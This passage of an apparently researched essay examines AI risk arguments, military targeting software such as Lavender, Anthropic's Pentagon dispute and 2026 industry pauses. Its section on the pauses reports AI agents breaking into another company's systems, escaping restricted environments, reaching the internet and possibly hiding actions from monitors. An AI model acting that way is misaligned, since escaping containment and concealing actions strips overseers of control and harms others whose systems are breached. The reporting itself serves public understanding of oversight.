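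Bostrom's wider concern is existential risk, the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people should maximise the probability of avoiding any such catastrophe. He supported it with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, because only extinction also prevents all the generations that might have followed.

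Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning repeats the fault that Horkheimer and Adorno found in the Enlightenment. He thinks Bostrom loses sight of individuals by replacing living people with an abstract "Earth-originating intelligent life", and gives a calculation the kind of authority that myths once had. Højme imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months and a few spacecraft that can carry people away. The seats would probably go to the rich and well connected, much as Cold War governments planned shelters for their own officials. The species would survive, but most of the people whom society already neglects would die.

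The best reply is that extinction would kill those neglected people too. Suppose the chance of an event that kills everyone is 1 in 1,000 each year. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives a year, several times the number who die on the roads, even without counting people not yet born. The objection in the asteroid story is to handing out the seats unfairly, and a lottery would answer it. People also don't have to be transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, to care about mankind as a whole. Anders, for example, distrusted nearly everything Bostrom hopes for, but he feared the death of mankind as much as anyone.

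Højme is more convincing about the arithmetic. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom took 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves an expected hundred million lives. Someone who trusted this result could refuse to pay for famine relief and instead fund a project with a minute chance of helping. But nobody can measure so small a change in risk, so in practice the answer depends on who makes the estimate. The American war planners had the same problem when one assumed percentage could double the size of their arsenal.

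Højme also objects to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might help work out which values it should follow, subject to human approval. He thinks human reviewers would bring back the disagreements the machine was supposed to settle. He is right about that, but the reviewers may still agree to veto a terrible future even if they disagree about which future is best.

### A vulnerable world and total administration

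Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear explosive at home from ordinary materials. He argues that we were partly lucky that real bombs need uranium or plutonium that only a large plant can produce.

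Ordinary policing would not be enough in such a world. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them in advance would still miss 80. Bostrom therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks wrong. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it. But he thinks a world with such a technology might need something like it, along with effective global government, to survive.

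Ellul warned that efficient police would have to watch everybody. Bostrom accepts much the same reasoning but thinks humanity may need such surveillance to survive. He mainly fears a person whom no organisation controls, whereas the critics of technology feared the organisation itself. The critics had good reason, since states, armies and militias did nearly all the mass killing in history. But this history is weak evidence about a future in which one person could do as much damage as an army.

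A dangerous technology is easier to control without mass surveillance if it has a bottleneck. Governments have kept atomic bombs out of private hands since 1945 without recording every conversation, because they could watch the plants and materials needed to make them. Advanced AI also has a bottleneck, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends control over computing power for this reason. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it. Controls on chips may therefore work much better before a model is trained than afterwards.

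Bostrom's remedy would also be very hard to reverse. A government that listened to every conversation could stop its opponents from organising long before they threatened it. If the black ball never came, people would have lost their freedom for nothing and might be unable to regain it.

### Competition selects the technology

Fear of rivals may also leave people with institutions that nobody wanted. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) explains this with a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. In this theory, societies adopt different tools and ways of organising themselves for many reasons. Those that become stronger or richer conquer or outgrow the others, or the others copy them to survive. In the long run, most of the world uses the winners' methods. Dafoe expected the theory to work best for large groups over long periods of intense rivalry, so he was not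 claiming that every invention must spread.

Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, when they had no serious rival at home or abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy.

The larger the advantage from automation, the sooner competition replaces firms that lack it. Suppose that firms which let AI make their decisions grow by 5 per cent a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 3 per cent. If the automated firms start with 1 per cent of the market, the ratio of their share to the others' is multiplied by 1.05/1.03 each year, and they need about 240 years to reach half. If the automated firms grow by 20 per cent a year instead, they need about 30 years. In practice imitation would be much faster than either, because managers copy rivals that are doing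 well before those rivals replace them.

Fear of falling behind can have the same effect even when the technology gives no real advantage. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most countries later signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme, partly because its leaders suspected that the Americans were cheating. As far as anyone knows, the weapons never gave it an advantage. Dafoe's theory explains why countries find it hard to give up a technology that wins wars, but the Soviet leaders needed better information about their rival more than better weapons.

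### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this account of competition to whole societies. Their argument starts from the reasons economies and states serve people as well as they do, and it doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power or that its designers make an unusual mistake. People have some explicit control over institutions, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. More of their control is implicit, because institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most production is by people and for people.

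If machines did the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers and human oversight would lose to firms that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and workers' buying power would shrink too. The change could begin before the machines were ready, because a firm that expects to replace its accountants in five years will stop training new ones and then need the machines.

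Governments would change in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. Even a dictator still needs people to staff his police and army. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An automated force would carry out such an order unless someone had designed it to refuse. Citizens also could not easily use one institution to rescue another, because companies that profit from AI would spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looked very prosperous.

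"Gradual Disempowerment" is the most complete account of how Mumford's fear might come true without a single ruler in command. But the need of employers and governments for people has protected those people less than the paper implies. Slave-owners depended entirely on the labour of people they treated abominably, and most of the policemen ordered to shoot Jews at Józefów did so. Needing workers restrains an employer or a government only when the workers can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies committed atrocities, and claim only that the need for people limited how bad those societies could become and how long they could last. Their comparison with oil states is also uncertain. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it.

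Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such scenarios technologically deterministic, and cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He thinks the scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight it. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The prospect of very powerful AI could therefore lead to strikes, new political parties or violent conflict before the technology arrived. He calls such a break a social singularity.

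Jedlička is right that a slide into powerlessness without any serious opposition is unlikely. But the opposition would have to come in time, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, and a demonstration works better while soldiers may refuse to fire. Roland's door also looks different under competition, because a country that stays outside may have to deal with one that has gone through. Conflict makes the gradual scenario less predictable but not necessarily less dangerous, since a frightened government might automate its police sooner.

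### Anders and the machine that never refuses

Several readers of Anders think he foresaw this. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies his idea of Promethean shame to people who compare their own thinking with the speed and scale of AI and find themselves inferior. It argues that they then adapt to the machines and hand over decisions, including some about life and death, partly to escape the burden of making them. Anders described people who stood by, "washing their hands in innocence", while responsibility passed to computers. The essay also treats the AI industry's demand for energy, water and data as a sign that the world is turning into one machine, as Anders feared.

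This argument is a good warning about responsibility, but it is harder to accept as a description of how people feel about AI. Plenty of people use a chatbot every day and feel no more ashamed than they do using a pocket calculator. We also can't infer from a data centre's demand for electricity whether the people who use it have stopped judging for themselves.

Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* gives the example of autonomous weapons. Supporters say that engineers can program these weapons with the law of war, so that they will never commit a massacre like the one at My Lai, where American soldiers murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers in 1968. But during that massacre a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his aircraft between the soldiers and some of the villagers to protect them, and nobody knows whether a machine would do that.

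The example supports both sides. Most of the soldiers at My Lai who disapproved did nothing to stop the killing, so a weapon that reliably refused to fire on civilians would have behaved better than they did. But a weapon that did whatever its commander wanted would have behaved worse than Thompson. Designers can build either, and the important questions are who sets the restrictions and whether a commander can remove them, which Anders would have called questions about the maxims built into the device.

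### A proof that nobody has understood

In September 2026 mathematicians faced a version of Weizenbaum's problem. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It ran to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Twelve days after the announcement, nobody had said publicly that they had read all of it.

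The mathematician Alexander Gamburd discussed the announcement that same month in his essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which establishes only that it is true. He doesn't object to computers as such. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases for the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the strategy and could explain it. Before OpenAI's announcement, another mathematician had taken half an hour on the telephone to explain the main ideas of a related proof that was partly machine-assisted.

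Gamburd grants that people could read the 166 pages. He worries more about later proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He expects such proofs because developers train their systems to produce proofs that the checker accepts and do not reward clarity. If mathematicians accept a proof they cannot follow, he argues, they will believe the theorem on authority, as medieval Christians believed truths they considered beyond human reason. He thinks this is what Horkheimer and Adorno meant when they wrote that thought was becoming an automatic process that machines could take over.

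One objection is that mathematicians already trust results they have not checked. Gamburd answers that such trust is like a promissory note, which any trained person could redeem by reading the proof, and that nobody could do this with an unreadable proof. This is a good answer if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but people who only need the result to be correct may not mind if the proof is unreadable. Doctors, for example, had good evidence that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

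Mathematics is the easiest field in which to rely on a result without understanding it, because a computer program can check each step of a proof, although people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. No program can confirm that a proposed bombing raid is justified. Understanding a plan is also not enough to make it good. The officers who prepared the American war plan of 1961 could explain how they had arrived at it, and it would have killed hundreds of millions of people.

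The circumstances of the announcement also fit Dafoe's theory rather well. According to Gamburd, OpenAI began the work because of a false rumour that somebody else had solved two famous problems. Two days before the company announced its result, its chief scientist published an essay expressing hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

### Organisation, competition or values?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the danger lies in the beliefs of whoever gives the orders. The essay infers from its count of mass killings that, as technology improves, outcomes should depend less on accidents and natural causes and more on what powerful people want. Hitler needed a state to carry out his wishes, but a small group with an obedient superintelligence might not. The worst outcomes may come from AI that does exactly what its owners ask, since an AI that perfectly followed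 Stalin's intentions would be a disaster.

The paper cites a survey of 1,084 people as evidence that dangerous wishes are common. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted to create a hell if none existed, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was between 19 and 25 per cent. The survey covered at least six countries, so it averaged fewer than 200 people in each, and respondents faced no consequences for agreeing with a statement. But the answers suggest that some people would not give up cruelty even if they could have everything else they wanted.

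The inference to AI is weaker than the point about Stalin. It assumes that the people in control will get what they intend. Bostrom doubts this because a machine may acquire the wrong goal, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt it because competition may override everyone's intentions. The historical count can't settle the question, since it deliberately excludes unintended deaths. The same study reports that the states it regards as clearly fanatical have only about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output, and it gives them little chance of catching up with American AI companies. In the near future, an ordinary government or company is therefore more likely to own the most powerful systems, though a fanatic could still take over either.

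A reader who blames the form of organisation will want armies and offices to keep people who can refuse an order. A reader who blames competition will want rivals to agree on limits and let each other check compliance. If the main danger is the values of whoever is in control, it is more important to keep fanatics away from the most powerful AI systems and to prevent any leader from using those systems to seize a country.

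These measures can work against one another. Soldiers who are free to refuse a criminal order may also refuse a lawful one, and a government that fears its neighbour may think that risk is too great. Spreading AI among many owners makes a single tyrant less dangerous, but it creates more rivals and gives more fanatics a chance to use it. Putting all AI under one authority would end the race, but everyone else would then depend on the values of the people who ran that authority. If machines had replaced its soldiers and officials, nobody inside it could refuse an order.

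## What military AI and the development race have shown so far

No army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines that cannot refuse an order. But in +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers describe how their army let a program of that name choose thousands of people to bomb in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. They say they spent about twenty seconds checking each choice. The investigation is probably the most detailed public account of an army using AI to pick people to kill.

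### Lavender and the Gospel

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after someone had assembled the evidence against each one. After the attack the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target it could bomb at home. There were tens of thousands of members, and Israeli intelligence had never kept track of the junior ones.

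To find them, Lavender learned from surveillance data what known members had in common, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of clues such a program could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, a number that depended on where officers set the threshold. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said they were under constant pressure to find more targets and lowered the threshold on days when they had run out.

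About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people the program had selected by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. From then on, the officers said, they were supposed to treat Lavender's selections much like orders. B. spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly listening to the voice to make sure the target was a man, because Hamas has no women in its military wing. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. His check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man whose brother in Hamas had given him an old phone. If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, the program had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

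Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, usually at night, when his family was there too. Two of the officers said the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army preferred unguided bombs for junior members because precision-guided bombs were expensive and in short supply.

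The civilian allowance matters more than the error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 strikes kills the marked man and five civilians, and that ten of the marked men were civilians as well. The strikes then kill 510 civilians. A program that made no mistakes would have prevented the ten wrong strikes and saved 60 of those civilians. The other 450 would still have died, because people, not Lavender, decided to bomb the marked men at home.

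The Gospel, an older system, proposes buildings rather than people as bombing targets. The same journalists had described it a few months earlier in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a phrase that comes from a former intelligence officer. According to The Conversation, the report found that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

### The army's denial and later reports

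The IDF rejected most of this in a reply to the *Guardian*. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and a commander to weigh the expected civilian deaths for each strike.

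The first part of the denial is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The second part may well describe the directives accurately, but the six officers were describing what they did in practice. An army can require independent checks and still leave its officers no time for them.

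None of the officers gave a name, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account, but later reports support some of it. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that on the afternoon of 7 October the army authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the attack but maintained that they were lawful. A report printed in the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, also found that the army had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the Israeli tools using data on Gaza residents that had appeared online, apparently by mistake, and questioned whether a phone's location is accurate enough for aiming a bomb.

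On the first day of the war, the army loosened its rules on how many deaths it would accept. It gave Lavender sweeping approval about two weeks later. This timing suggests that automation did not cause the higher number of accepted deaths, although some critics inside the army blamed it. People had already decided to kill on that scale when the program supplied thousands of extra people to whom officers could apply the new rules. That increase is good evidence for the capacity claim.

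The evidence for the detachment claim is more mixed. B. said that he had added nothing as a human being except a stamp of approval, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." The clerk in the railway timetable office might have described his work in a similar way. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists three likely reasons for such hurried checks: fatigue, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own doubts. Only automation bias has much to do with AI. The officers also still thought about what they were doing. One was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill an ordinary foot soldier, and called such people "garbage targets".

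### Crimes of dispassion

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, made the most direct use of the critique of technology in this debate before the public had heard of Lavender. *Crimes of Dispassion* opens with Anders's letter to the Hiroshima pilot Claude Eatherly. Renic and Schwarz are replying to people who think autonomous weapons would make war more moral by removing emotion from it. They think this misreads the history of atrocity, because some of the worst killing has been systematic and largely dispassionate. A system that sorts people into categories and processes them encourages its users to see the targets as worth less. It also weakens their capacity for moral judgement, because the routine leaves them little to judge.

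According to Utrecht University's summary, Renic and Schwarz compare Lavender's sorting of people with the way the Nazis classified them. The comparison would be unfair if it were about purpose. The Nazis classified Jews by their grandparents, and nothing a Jew did could change the result, whereas Lavender was supposed to find members of an armed group, whom the laws of war allow an enemy to attack. The comparison is stronger when it is about method. An SS court punished Max Täubner for letting his men run wild, but not for murdering Jews, which shows that an organisation can dislike cruelty and still commit mass murder. But the Holocaust is a poor example of killing without passion, because many of the men who organised it hated their victims.

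The American roboticist Ron Arkin is among those who make the opposing case. *War criminality* (2022), published by Article 36, a group that wants to ban some of these weapons, quotes a summary of his argument that a machine would not get angry or frightened or seek revenge, and could stop killing the moment killing became unlawful. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* reports a similar argument by the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who adds that a machine would not conceal what it had done. Peretko doubts that a program could reliably apply the law. A wounded soldier, for example, may or may not still be a legal target, depending on how badly he is hurt. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* answers the complaint about dehumanising war by arguing that war tends to bring out the worst in human beings, so having fewer of them involved might be an improvement.

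B. would agree with much of this. He said he had far more trust in a statistical mechanism "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ...". He may be right about the soldier. But the army has not published how often officers picked the wrong man when they assembled the evidence themselves, so we can't tell whether Lavender's 10 per cent error rate was better or worse than theirs.

The way the army used the program also counts against Arkin's argument. Software that searches intelligence files faster than people can would leave analysts more time to check each name, which RUSI thinks could in theory make their decisions much more accurate. The army instead used the time it saved to approve more names. An unemotional machine also does not remove anger from a war if the people who set its threshold are angry. Marcuse had found the same mixture of efficiency and passion in wartime Germany.

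In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the moral objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-distance weapons that people guide. An objection based on distance would also apply to weapons used long before AI. The crew of a bomber over Hamburg in 1943 did not see whom they killed and did not try to find out who was a soldier. Lavender is new in that a machine suggests the person to be killed, and its user may have no way of finding out why.

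Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, has since argued that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armies that depend on AI. That may be true of some teams that choose targets, but not of everyone who supplies them.

### Companies that refuse the army

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from American military drones. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest gave Google's leaders a reason to stay out of such work for several years, but other firms took over the project, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

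Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is now in a much more serious dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, though it did not object to the weapons as such. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two different laws. The government had previously used this label mostly for firms with ties to foreign enemies.

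Anthropic sued over both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the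 government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about who should be able to refuse. Mumford feared automation because machines do not disobey, but Anthropic had trained its model to disobey in a limited way, by declining certain tasks. The Pentagon objected to this. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that soldiers would sleep better knowing "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic and an army can't easily plan around a supplier's moral objections. Weber, who expected officials to obey in the end, would have sympathised. But Michael's argument holds only if somebody else in the chain can refuse a criminal order, which becomes less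 likely as machines do more of the work.

The refusal has so far affected the war less than either side's language suggests, and it has not ruined Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic estimates that its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised 81.3 billion dollars when it went public on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in a stock market listing.

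### The talks in Geneva

Governments could settle the question themselves by agreeing on what autonomous weapons may do. They have been discussing such rules for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. It produced a two-year mandate to draw up an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, which may or may not be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a report that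 Russia drew out the negotiations to prevent stricter limits. Members decide by consensus, so one country could block the stronger text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

A majority can also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. A group of governments did this for anti-personnel landmines after similar talks under the same convention disappointed them, and 122 countries signed the resulting ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but most of the world stopped using the mines. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the ban. Most of the countries that gave up the mines did not expect an invasion, and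 these five decided to leave when they began to expect one. This fits Ellul's argument from competition, and Dafoe's later version of it, very well.

### Is the development race running on momentum?

Three recent events seem to support the momentum claim, that technical projects outlive their purpose.

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or surpass people at nearly all mental work. Critics complained the commission gave little evidence that the Chinese government was running such a programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see the project as a bid for domination and might sabotage it.

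A year after the commission's report, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for training AI to do research. Several of the department's laboratories date from the Manhattan Project, but the two efforts have little else in common. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon in secret, Genesis is public and is supposed to speed up work in areas such as new materials and fusion power.

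Neither of these is a good example of momentum, because the purpose has not lapsed. American officials want to stay ahead of China, which has capable AI companies. The situation is closer to 1942 than to the end of 1944, when the fear of a German bomb had lost its basis. The commission may have exaggerated the danger, but the government would still be responding to a real rival.

Anthropic's safety policy is a better test of whether competition or momentum drives AI development. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, yet the company's main safety promise now depended on what other companies were doing. This change looks more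 like the result of competition than of momentum, since Anthropic gave its competitors as the reason in the new policy.

That same month, Anthropic refused to give way to Hegseth, although it must have known this could be expensive. One explanation for why it kept this promise and gave up the other is that competition puts much more pressure on a promise to stop training. If Anthropic stops and its rivals do not, one of them may still produce the dangerous model a few months later. Refusing to let Claude fire a weapon, however, keeps Claude from firing it whatever anyone else does.

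### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against momentum comes from OpenAI, which stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. In July its agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

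Opinion inside the industry was also shifting. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar line in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and co-operation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own but made no such commitment on pace, which again depends on rivals.

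The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and "reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired these faults, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed everything that affected its safeguards for released products,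 but the groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI stopped, at some loss to itself, without a court or a government forcing it to, so the simple version of the momentum claim, that nobody can stop such a project once it is moving, is wrong. But a car factory also stops the line when a machine is injuring people, then starts it again, and nobody takes this as a sign that it may give up making cars. OpenAI paused to repair its containment and never suggested that it might abandon the models it was training. Rotblat left Los Alamos because the reason for the bomb had gone. A comparable test for an AI company would be a discovery that it could not make its models safe, or that its rivals had stopped, and neither has happened yet.

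The record is also very short. South Africa needed about two years to dismantle six bombs, and the decline in American and Russian arsenals took decades to become clear. Two pauses within three months could be the start of a habit or a reaction to an unusual number of embarrassing incidents in one summer. OpenAI's response would be more informative if repairs took three months instead of 11 days and a competitor was about to release a better model.

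### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, nine days after the second pause began, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, set up an internal team to test the monitoring, have an outside auditor test it again, and have a committee of independent directors make sure faults are corrected. The accord contains no promise to slow down AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

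On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). It first met in late October. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is investigating several of the companies. Its investigation has legal force, which the accord lacks. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the commission will probably demand documents and testimony from executives.

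At a meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted some deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so a company could hire its auditor before anyone has settled the minimum that the auditor should expect. The companies only "aim" to hold the first meeting of the directors' committee by 31 January.

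Under the accord, the companies choose and pay their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them and sees a giant loophole in the arrangement. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably help her business, but the question is fair. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave their highest grade to many that turned out to be nearly worthless.
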